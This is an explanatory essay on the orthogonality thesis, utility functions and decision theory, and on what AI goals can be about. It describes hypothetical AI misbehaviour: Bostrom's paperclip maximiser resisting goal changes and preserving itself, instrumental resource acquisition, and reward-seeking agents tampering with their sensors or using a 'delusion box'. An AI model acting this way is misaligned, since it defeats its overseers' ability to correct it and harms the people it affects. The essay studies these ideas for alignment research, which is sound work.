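# The range of possible values: why intelligence does not fix an agent's goals, and whether an AI would share human moral concepts

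## Values, goals and moral theories

An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, which includes people and could include machines. An agent's values are what it cares about, and the range of possible values is everything that any agent could care about. Moral philosophers study one part of that range. They propose moral theories, general accounts of which acts are right or which outcomes are good, and argue over which theory is correct. An agent may care about nothing that appears in any of these theories. Some people spend most of their free time collecting stamps, which is not a goal in any moral theory, and a machine's values could be much stranger.

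Much of the recent interest in the subject comes from artificial intelligence (AI). If engineers build machines that plan better than people do, a lot depends on the goals those machines have. Examining whether a very clever machine would have sensible goals requires a few terms that philosophers and economists developed for other purposes. These terms are easiest to explain with an imaginary machine.

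### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In his example, a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing the machine's goals. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom calls the goal "completely arbitrary", and the example depends on this arbitrariness. The machine could do all this without hating anyone or misunderstanding what people would have preferred.

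A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips might spend most of its time mining iron, building power stations and improving its own software, all of which are instrumental goals. The test is whether the agent would still want something that no longer served a further goal. If the machine learned that one of its power stations could contribute nothing more to paperclip production, it would lose interest in that power station.

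Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent can place no final value on its own existence and still have reason to preserve it, because a running paperclip machine makes more paperclips than a scrapped one. The machine would also have reason to resist a change of goal, since it judges the change by how many paperclips would result, and it would make fewer if it came to want staples. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will often share instrumental goals such as self-preservation, better technology and more resources. He compares this to filing a tax return, which serves almost anyone's purposes, though nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. An agent's final goals can therefore be hard to infer from its behaviour, since an agent that gathers resources might want them for nearly anything.

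Modest goals do not always lead to modest behaviour either. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it chooses whatever action makes success most probable. After making them, it could count them again, then build better instruments and count once more. Each check would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded, and Bostrom notes that it would keep acquiring resources for further checks as long as no other action made success more probable.

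The paperclip maximiser is a convenient example because it has one explicit final goal that never changes, but this makes it a poor model of a human being. A person's drives compete, and often no single one overrides the others. A person's goals can also change. Someone who decides to have a child may not yet love the child for its own sake, but expect to later.

### Preferences and utility functions

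Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, offers a more exact way to describe what an agent wants. It begins with outcomes, which are the things an agent's preferences rank. An outcome can be a state of the world, a whole history, or a history that includes the agent's own acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines outcomes as the objects of non-instrumental preferences, which ties them to final goals. In its example, a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella cares about staying dry and having free hands, and cares about the umbrella only because it affects those. The paperclip maximiser cares only about the total number of paperclips in a history, so two histories with the same total are equally good to it, whatever happens to the people in them.

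A preference ordering ranks outcomes from least to most preferred, with ties allowed. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. If only the order of the numbers matters, then 1, 2 and 3 represent the same preferences as 1, 50 and 51.

Ranking outcomes from worst to best is not enough to determine what an agent will choose under risk. Suppose two machines both prefer more paperclips to fewer, and each can have either 600 paperclips for certain or a three-in-four chance of 1,000 and otherwise none. For the first machine, utility equals the number of paperclips. The gamble has an expected utility of ¾ × 1,000 = 750, which is more than 600, so the machine gambles. For the second, utility is the square root of the number. The certain 600 has a utility of about 24.5 and the gamble only ¾ × 31.6, or about 23.7, so the machine takes the certain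 paperclips. The machines choose differently even though they rank all certain outcomes the same way. Utilities therefore have to represent how much better one outcome is than another, relative to the gaps between other outcomes.

An agent's attitude to gambles supplies that information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1. Bangkok's number is then the probability of Cardiff at which this person likes a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that probability is ¾, Bangkok gets ¾. The two end points are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the new scale describes the same preferences.

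In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this procedure succeeds. Their theorem concerns preferences over gambles with known probabilities, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
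- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that offers some chance of B and otherwise a third thing is at least as good as one that offers the same chance of A and otherwise that same third thing.

If an agent's preferences meet all four, some utility function represents them, in the sense that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. To find the expected utility of a gamble, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

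EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Conversely, any agent that ranks gambles by expected utility meets the four conditions. The theorem shows that a suitable utility function exists, but it does not imply that the agent represents this function internally or ever calculates expected utility.

The usual defence of transitivity is that agents who violate it lose money. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, B for C and C for A, paying a little at some point, and end up with A again and less money. Continuity sounds wrong to people who would accept no chance of death for ten dollars, though the same people will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, which carries a small risk of death. Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a draw from 100 tickets decides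 the prize. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. The second is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the $2,500 gamble in the second. The second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain money in the first to prefer the $2,400 gamble in the second.

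No utility function over sums of money fits that common pattern. One can be made to fit by counting the regret of losing a sure $2,400 as part of the outcome, but then the fit depends largely on how the outcomes are described. The theorem shows that an agent has a utility function if its preferences meet certain conditions, not that every agent has one. Many human preferences apparently don't meet those conditions, at least when the outcomes are plain amounts of money.

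The four conditions leave open a wide range of possible values because they limit how preferences fit together, not what the preferences are about. The outcomes could be holidays, sums of money, lives saved or paperclips. A machine that always picks the option with the highest expected number of paperclips meets all four conditions, though most people do not. A utility function can also represent unselfish preferences, such as those of a parent who would die to save a child.

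### Utility functions without utilitarianism

The word "utility" was used in ethics before decision theory adopted it, and the two meanings are easily confused. The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, used it for pleasure or happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, they held that an act is right if and only if it produces the greatest available total of good minus bad, counting everyone, and that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Their theory is about what everyone ought to do, whereas a utility function in decision theory describes what a particular agent in fact prefers. A sadist with consistent preferences has a utility function, even though utilitarians would condemn most of what the sadist does to satisfy those preferences.

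Utilitarians add up welfare across people, but decision theorists cannot simply add up different agents' utilities, because each agent's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by a thousand leaves his preferences unchanged, but would make his utilities far outweigh Alice's in any total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the problem to assuming that an A in differential equations equals an A in basket weaving. To calculate a total, a utilitarian needs a further way to compare people's welfare, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not provide.

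Preference utilitarians come closest to joining goals and moral theories, since they hold that acts are right when they satisfy preferences as far as possible. But theirs is still a theory of what agents ought to do. If they put no restriction on whose preferences count, they might even have to say that other agents should give some weight to the paperclip maximiser's preferences. The maximiser can want paperclips without having any view about what agents ought to do.

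The word "consequentialism" can cause a similar confusion. In ethics it names the family of moral theories on which the rightness of acts depends on the ranking of their outcomes, the most familiar being utilitarianism. Some writers on AI also call a machine "consequentialist" when it chooses actions by predicting their results. A deliberately absurd theory mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, shows how the two uses differ. Someone who believes this theory has a belief about right and wrong, presumably a false one, but may be too lazy to act on it. A machine built to maximise the number of goats in Texas would keep breeding them, and could do so without any beliefs about right and wrong.

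The paperclip maximiser works in the same way. Suppose it has two plans. One yields ten billion paperclips and leaves the cities standing, and the other yields eleven billion because it also uses the steel in the cities. The machine predicts both results, compares the totals and picks the second plan, without ever considering whether the plan is right. It may know that people consider the plan monstrous, and it will use that knowledge to predict how they will resist. The machine is somewhat like a utilitarian, who also looks to outcomes and maximises. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, including that pleasure and pain alone determine the value of outcomes and that equal benefits to different people matter equally. Nothing in the machine's procedure corresponds to these two claims, and even where the likeness holds, only the utilitarian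 is making a claim about what is right.

Behaviour of this kind is value-driven, meaning the agent chooses it because the behaviour or its results rate well by what the agent cares about, whether or not it is right under any moral theory. Moral conduct can be value-driven too. Some people keep promises because they care about doing so, and a utility function can represent this because an outcome can include the fact that the agent broke its word.

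### Where the idea came from

The idea that an agent can reason well and want almost anything is much older than computers. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason discovers causes and effects but cannot by itself move anyone to act, so that even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. Hume was writing about human beings, but in 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, considered minds in general. He placed all of humanity in a tiny dot within a far larger space of possible minds and warned against generalising from the dot to the rest. In a passage from the same year that Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky recalls pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if her attractiveness did not depend on the mind of the creature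 looking at her. Bostrom gave the idea its standard name and wording in a 2012 paper. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, where intelligence means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Alongside the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom described a machine that only counts the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, and another that calculates the digits of pi for ever. He cited Hume in support, but argued that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong about motivation.

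### Possible, likely and right

Three questions about values are easy to confuse: which values an agent could have, which values the agents people build are likely to have, and which values are right. The orthogonality thesis answers only the first, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. In the same paper, he suggests that a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values. That claim concerns the second question, so it needs separate support from facts about how engineers build such systems. Bostrom mostly sets aside the question of which values are right because, he argues, a system can fail every moral standard and still be very powerful.

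Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A proof that a coherent agent could want only paperclips would not show how likely a company's next system is to be like that. Even if every system built so far shared ordinary human values, philosophers could still dispute whether those values are the right ones. Settling that dispute would leave open whether a machine that understood the answer would care about it.

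## How many different values are possible

In mathematics, a function assigns exactly one output to each input. It needs no formula or pattern, so a table that pairs cities with arbitrary numbers is a function. For a utility function from the set of outcomes O to the set of real numbers ℝ, mathematicians write

u: O → ℝ

In *Instrumental Divergence*, a paper on how an agent with unknown goals would behave, Gallow treats each outcome as a complete way the world could be, and the set of all such functions as the space of all possible desires.

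That set contains many duplicates, such as the two scales for the holiday destinations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two functions u and u′ represent the same preferences over gambles when

u′ = au + b, with a greater than 0.

Rescaling in this way turns every expected utility EU into a × EU + b, which leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged as long as a is positive. A negative a would reverse all the preferences.

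Even after rescaling, three outcomes in a fixed order allow infinitely many different preferences. In the holiday example, we can always set Amsterdam to 0 and Cardiff to 1, but Bangkok can still take any value in between, and each value implies different choices between gambles. With n outcomes and no ties, n − 2 values remain free.

### Counting rankings

Without gambles, only the order of the outcomes matters, and a finite number of outcomes has a finite number of orders. Three outcomes have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 strict rankings. Allowing ties adds three rankings in which two outcomes share first place, three in which two share last place, and one in which all three are equal, for a total of 13. Ten outcomes have 3,628,800 strict rankings, or 102,247,563 rankings if ties are allowed. Each of these rankings has a utility function, because every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set has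 one.

The number of possible rankings grows very quickly as outcomes gain features. Suppose an agent cares only about which of ten people are healthy at the end of the year. Ten yes-or-no features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes. The number of strict rankings is 1,024 × 1,023 × … × 1, written 1,024!, which is about 5 × 10²⁶³⁹. Allowing ties raises the count to about 4 × 10²⁸⁰². For comparison, the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms.

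Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, so it selects one of these rankings once the welfare in each outcome is fixed. If health adds the same amount to each person's welfare, the ranking depends only on the number of healthy people. The outcomes then fall into eleven tiers, with 252 outcomes tied in the middle tier. If illness is worse for some people than for others, total utilitarianism gives a different ranking.

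Another agent might put the first person's health above everything else, use the second person's only to break ties, and so on down the list. That goal would be strange, but it is easy to state. Most rankings are harder to state because they follow no rule. A typical one might put outcome 617 above outcome 12 and outcome 12 above outcome 890.

There are slightly more than 2⁸⁷⁶⁹ strict rankings, so giving each its own code number takes 8,770 bits (binary digits). A different code could give some rankings much shorter descriptions, as with the priority list above. But there are fewer than 2⁸⁷⁶⁰ strings shorter than 8,760 bits, so under any code fewer than one ranking in 500 has a description that short. Fewer than one in 10³⁰ has a description shorter than 8,669 bits. For nearly all rankings, the shortest description is about as long as a complete list.

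That hardly matters in this example, because 8,770 bits is about 1,100 bytes and any computer could store the list. With 300 yes-or-no features, however, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ outcomes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine could rank them all only by using a rule far shorter than a list, and almost none of the possible rankings can be produced by such a rule. So most of the mathematically possible values are ones that no physical agent could have.

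### Infinite sets of outcomes

If there is no upper limit on the number of paperclips, the set of outcomes is infinite. There are then more utility functions on this set than possible computer programs, even if we count only the functions that rate each number of paperclips either 0 or 1.

The proof uses an argument that the mathematician Georg Cantor published in 1891. A program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs can go into one endless list, with the shortest first. The programs that rate every number of paperclips either 0 or 1 form a list of their own. A new function can then give zero paperclips the opposite of the first program's rating on that second list, one paperclip the opposite of the second program's, and so on. This function disagrees with every program on the list at least once, so no program computes it. Nearly all functions are incomputable in the sense that the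 computable ones fit on a list and the set of all functions does not.

Writing a utility function into a machine means giving it a procedure that calculates the utility of any outcome in a finite time. Only computable functions have such a procedure, but some uncomputable functions can still be clearly defined. For example, if all programs are numbered, n paperclips could have a utility of 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether a program will stop. A machine could store the definition and work out some of the utilities. If it ran program 40 and the program stopped, it would know that 40 paperclips had a utility of 1, but it would have to guess about many other numbers. The problem mostly disappears if there are finitely many outcomes, because a program can simply list the utility of each one,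 at least if the utilities are whole numbers or fractions.

Some rankings of infinitely many outcomes cannot be represented by any utility function. Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by the volume of clean water and, where the volumes are equal, by the length of gold wire, and both quantities can be any positive real number. A utility function would have to give each volume of water its own interval of utilities, to leave room for the different lengths of wire. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more possible volumes than fractions, so no such function exists. The agent's preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, although they are easy to understand.

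A function can also be computable but useless as a goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, gives the example of making the SHA512 value of the universe's quantum state equal 0 as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard procedure that scrambles any file into 512 bits, with no known way of working backwards. The goal can be stated in one sentence, but nobody would know how to pursue it, however much they were paid.

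### Random utility functions

People who want to predict the behaviour of an agent with unknown goals sometimes imagine drawing its utility function at random, which requires giving each function a probability. These probabilities can't all be equal, even if only computable functions are included, because there are infinitely many of them and the total would be either zero or infinite rather than one.

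Arbital's *Random utility function* proposes weighting them by simplicity. Each function U gets the weight

2^(−K(U))

where K(U), the Kolmogorov complexity of U, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. This is roughly the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. A function that needs 20 bits gets about a million times the weight of one that needs 40.

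Arbital treats this as a first attempt and suggests amendments. Some programs never finish and so specify no utility function. The formula may also put almost all the probability on extremely simple programs, and it includes goals that nobody could pursue in practice, such as the SHA512 goal. Arbital distinguishes the proposal from picking an existing agent at random and using its utility function, and from giving every outcome an independent random number. Independent numbers would almost always produce the patternless kind of function described above, which no agent could optimise.

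A preference for short programs is a substantial assumption. A commenter on the online post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* rejects the idea that a reasonable utility function must have low complexity, because human values are complex. If they are, simplicity weighting gives them less weight from the start, and the longer their shortest program is, the less weight they get.

That length depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite a theorem that Kolmogorov complexity differs by at most a constant between any two universal machines, which are machines that can run any program. The constant is roughly the length of the program that makes one machine imitate the other. But the complexity is in an exponent, so if the imitating program takes 1,000 bits, a function's weight can differ between the two machines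 by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

Someone could easily rig the result by changing any ordinary language so that the single bit 0 is a complete program for counting paperclips, while every other program starts with a 1 and then continues as before. The new language can do everything the old one could, using programs one bit longer, but the paperclip function now has a weight of ½. The same method would work for human welfare.

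Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, discusses this problem for predictions, where researchers have used the same kind of weighting since the 1960s. After a long run of zeros, the simplest continuation is more zeros on a "natural" machine but a switch to ones on a "gruesome" machine. Defenders of the method reply that predictions based on different machines converge as more data arrive. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, therefore hold that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. Neth answers that no computer can calculate the weights exactly, and that computable approximations do not always converge.

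The reply about predictions does not help with a utility function drawn before anyone has observed the agent, because there are no data yet to reduce the effect of the choice of machine. For short sequences, Rathmanner and Hutter recommend feeding in prior knowledge first. For an agent, that would include facts about how its makers built it, and enough of those facts would largely determine the probabilities.

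A bad choice of machine can have extreme effects. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that weights possible environments by simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They prove that for any computable way of behaving, some choice of universal machine makes AIXI stick to that behaviour as long as it expects more than a minimal reward from doing so. With that machine, AIXI is nearly certain that any deviation would bring zero reward for ever. The weights here are on environments rather than goals, but they come from the same kind of formula. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that even if we allow only natural machines, such as those that a standard reference machine can imitate with a short program, someone still has to choose the reference machine.

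### Random in a different sense

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to express ignorance about an agent's goals without mentioning programs. Tarsney assumes a finite set of at least three outcomes, with utilities between 0 and 1, and calls a utility function randomly generated if its probability distribution meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of different outcomes never makes an assignment more or less probable.
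- It is regular, so no region of possible assignments with a non-zero volume has zero probability.
- It is almost surely non-uniform, so the probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero.

Gallow has a similar aim but also assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how much an agent likes one outcome gives no information about how much it likes the others. Tarsney does not make this assumption because ignorance alone does not justify it. It would also describe most people poorly, since someone who is pleased to find one lost glove will usually be pleased to find the other.

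Symmetry and simplicity give very different probabilities. For the ten people, symmetry makes all strict rankings equally probable, so the strict priority list has a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻²⁶⁴⁰. If the list takes 200 bits in some programming language, its simplicity weight is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ times its probability under symmetry. A ranking drawn under symmetry will almost certainly have no pattern, whereas simplicity weighting strongly favours rankings that have one.

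### From counts to probabilities

Counting can show that most preferences have some feature in common. Turner, in *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, takes one set of preferences, relabels the outcomes in every possible way, and calculates what share of the results have the feature. Suppose one action leads to outcome A, and another lets the agent choose between B and C. Of the six strict rankings, four put B or C first, so most rankings favour the action that keeps a choice open. This count implies a two-in-three chance that an agent will take that action only if the process that produces agents is equally likely to produce each ranking. If the process produces only agents that rank A first, the chance is zero.

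The result also depends on what counts as an outcome. Turner finds no such tendency when the outcomes are complete records of an agent's actions and observations.

A large number of possible minds makes it easier to believe that one of them wants only paperclips, but showing that such an agent is possible takes a separate argument. Arbital notes that if descriptions of minds are a million bits long, the claim that some mind has a given property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. Arbital concedes that this argument is extremely generic, since it can be made equally well for any property. The argument also fails when the property is contradictory. For example, no strict ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, however many outcomes there are.

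Estimating how likely an agent is to have particular values requires facts about how agents come about, as well as a count of the possible values. Almost none of the 26¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of a thousand letters are readable English, but almost any page from an English library is readable because writers do not choose letters at random. Similarly, how likely a machine is to have human values depends on how people make it. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, but accepts as a fair concern that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want any one of the other things it could want.

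## What an agent's values can be about

The outcomes discussed so far have been paperclip totals, holidays and lists of healthy people, but an agent could care about many other kinds of things. Each kind requires the agent to represent different things. An agent that wants certain inputs doesn't need to represent what causes them, while an agent that wants to be honest has to keep track of what it believes and what it has said. The table gives one example of each main kind. A single agent could have values of several kinds, as most people do.

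| What the agent cares about | Example of a goal | What it must be able to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward or sensory input | Receive as much reward as possible | Its future inputs, and how its actions change them |
| The present state of the world | Keep a greenhouse at 20°C | The greenhouse, including parts it cannot currently observe |
| Whole histories | Have as much diamond as possible exist for as long as possible | The past and the future as well as the present |
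| Its own acts and rules | Never tell a lie | What it has said, and what counts as a lie |
| Its own character | Be an agent that would refuse a bribe | Its own reasons, and what it would do in situations that may never arise |
| What other people want | Give Ann whatever she wants | Ann's preferences, and how her behaviour reveals them |
| Mathematical facts | Find out whether a certain program ever stops | The question, and how likely each answer is |
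| Other possible universes | Have a certain moving pattern exist in as many universes as possible | Universes with different laws, and how to recognise the pattern in them |

### A reward signal or diamonds in the world

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, a system receives numbers called rewards as it acts and learns to make their total high. An agent could want reward for its own sake, though a system trained this way need not. Another agent might have the existence of diamonds as its final goal. If both agents have a camera, and a device gives reward for each diamond in the picture, then as long as the camera is accurate, both will collect diamonds and nobody could tell them apart by watching.

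*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid world where an agent that wants reward would act differently from one that wants diamonds in a goal area. The agent moves around the grid, pushing rocks and diamonds, and sees only four nearby tiles. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. By visiting a certain tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, which stays there wherever the agent goes, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The grid contains one real diamond. An agent that wants reward does best by covering all four tiles of its view with fakes and then going to the goal area. The fakes don't help an agent that wants diamonds in the goal area, because they add no real diamonds and make the existing one harder to find.

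The first agent has not been fooled and may know exactly how many real diamonds there are. The second may know exactly how much reward it is giving up. They could agree on every fact about the grid and still act differently. The reward-seeking agent does have one reason to leave the lens alone, since it also uses the camera to find its way, but Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears if the reward comes from a separate sensor.

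Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, recounts a more general argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, let 1 be the highest possible reward, and let r be the average reward it could earn without the box. Trying to use the box is worth at least p, and ignoring it is worth at most pr + (1 − p). If r is 0.8, trying the box is better once p exceeds 5/6, and the agent can raise p by exploring.

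Ring and Orseau argue that the box would also attract an agent that wants to see a particular result and one that wants to predict its next observation correctly. They make an exception for an agent that seeks observations it considered improbable, presumably because a box it controls would offer few surprises.

### Utility calculated from a model

Hibbard's solution is to calculate utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculates utility from what the model implies about the environment. He compares this to how he thinks about his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, so he counts them as reasonably happy. If the model leaves several possibilities open, the agent takes the expected utility:

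u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here h is the record of actions and observations so far, q is the model, and z is one possible history of the things the model describes. The sum covers every such history.

In one of Hibbard's examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and is then reset at random. At each step the agent guesses the switch's next position, and it gets a utility of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if not. It normally sees the switch but can overwrite what it sees. If it doesn't, it can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it does, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to. If the utility function instead compared the guess with what the agent sees, the agent could overwrite what it sees to match every guess and average 1.

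*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) draws the same contrast more generally. A utility function that depends only on the underlying state gives an agent no incentive to delude itself, but one that depends on the reward signal is highest in states where a delusion keeps the signal at its maximum.

Hibbard's argument rests on two examples, and he acknowledges that it does not cover a broad class of agents. The switch example depends on the world being partly random. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so it would have no reason to keep its observations accurate.

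The larger difficulty is connecting the goal to the model. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the agent must later match the description of the goal to something in that model. Hibbard gives the example of a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. If nothing in the learned model corresponds to John Smith, the agent fails or keeps searching. The match can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from the first model to the second, a utility function written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the world hadn't changed.

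### AIXI without rewards

AIXI, an idealised agent that gives more weight to simpler possible environments, originally maximised reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend it to any continuous utility function over histories of actions and inputs. "Continuous" means roughly that a long enough beginning of a history almost determines its utility.

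Without this restriction, there may be no best plan. In the paper's example, an agent receives 1 − 1/t for taking a certain action for the first time at step t. It gets 1/2 at step two and 2/3 at step three, so waiting one more step is always better, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

The extension must also handle histories that end. Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses eventually stop making predictions, which can be read as a chance that the agent dies. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise ends the history. The first reward is multiplied by ½, and the multiplier halves with each step. If the agent gets no reward after the history ends, always choosing the safe action has an expected value of 1, and always choosing the risky action has an expected value of 2/3.

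Wyeth and Hutter suggest another reading, in which the agent does not know what happens after the predictions stop. They examine a rule that assumes the worst. The lowest reward in this example is 1, so under this rule taking the risk is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice. The two cases use the same predictions about the environment and differ only in how they treat endings.

Even this general version of AIXI cannot simply be given diamonds as a goal, because its utility function still rates actions and inputs. The online article *ontology identification* explains that this is hard to fix because AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, judged only by how well they predict its inputs. A program might predict a webcam's pictures perfectly without containing anything a designer could recognise as a diamond. If the utility function rated pictures of diamonds instead, AIXI would arrange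 to have such pictures shown to its webcam.

One possible remedy is to allow only hypotheses in a more readable form, such as networks of causes and effects, in which a designer can refer to whatever causes the picture of a diamond. Hibbard's examples use such networks. But a network could also work by simulating some other program, and then the diamonds would be just as hard to find in it.

### Histories, rules and the limits of reward

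Many ordinary goals are about a course of events. Someone may want to visit every country once, or to treat two children equally over the years, and the present state of the world does not show whether they have succeeded. Many moral theories include rules about one's own acts, and these often have the same form. A utility function over whole histories can represent all of these goals.

Rewards in reinforcement learning are usually Markov, which means they depend only on the current state and action, and sometimes on the state that follows. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that such rewards cannot express some tasks. One kind of task they consider is a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. A reward function expresses such a task if every acceptable policy earns the highest possible total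 and every other policy earns less.

Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one of the states. As an illustration, imagine a van that alternates between two villages and sells either tea or coffee in each. Its owner wants it to sell tea in one village and coffee in the other, but does not mind which is which. Let T₁ be the total reward the van collects over time for selling tea in the first village, C₂ the total for selling coffee in the second, and so on. Then, whatever the rewards are,

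(T₁ + C₂) + (C₁ + T₂) = (T₁ + T₂) + (C₁ + C₂).

The left side adds the totals for the two acceptable policies, and the right side does the same for the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earns 10, the unacceptable ones earn 20 between them, so at least one earns 10 or more. No choice of rewards gives both acceptable policies higher totals than both unacceptable ones.

Another example is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction. Four policies do this, one for each direction, but no reward based only on the agent's position and current move can make all four better than every other policy.

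Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small test settings, most with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting had some sets that no Markov reward could express, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient procedure that produces a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. For some tasks, though, each of several environments has a suitable reward function, but no single function works in all of them.

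The owner of the van could solve the problem by having the state also record which drink the van sold last, and giving a reward of 1 for selling the other drink. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that the limits apply to rewards defined on the same states that describe the environment. Researchers often add this kind of memory with a "reward machine", which tracks how far a task has progressed. In a mining example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent that reaches the marketplace earns 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum, but nothing if it did the steps in the wrong order.

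Using several rewards at once also helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of Markov rewards can pick out that set. The van's owner could count tea stops with one reward and coffee stops with another, and require a minimum of each.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which no single number can represent an agent's preferences and a two-part reward is necessary. The second part matters only when the first is tied, as with the agent that cared about gold wire only when the volumes of water were equal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes Abel and colleagues' theorem as a limit on one way of writing goals down. That seems right, because the van's task is a possible goal. A utility function over histories can express it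 by assigning 1 to histories in which the van follows an acceptable policy and 0 to the rest.

### Character, other people, mathematics and other universes

Abel and colleagues also describe two policies that differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. The policies earn the same reward in every case, so no reward function can rank one above the other. An agent could still care about the difference, just as a person may want to be someone who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one.

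To have a goal like this, an agent needs a model of itself, which AIXI does not really have. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI believes that it acts on its environment from outside and that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Arbital mentions an odder goal about the agent itself, which is to make paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. This goal requires a particular way of thinking as well as a result, so Arbital does not claim that the orthogonality thesis covers it.

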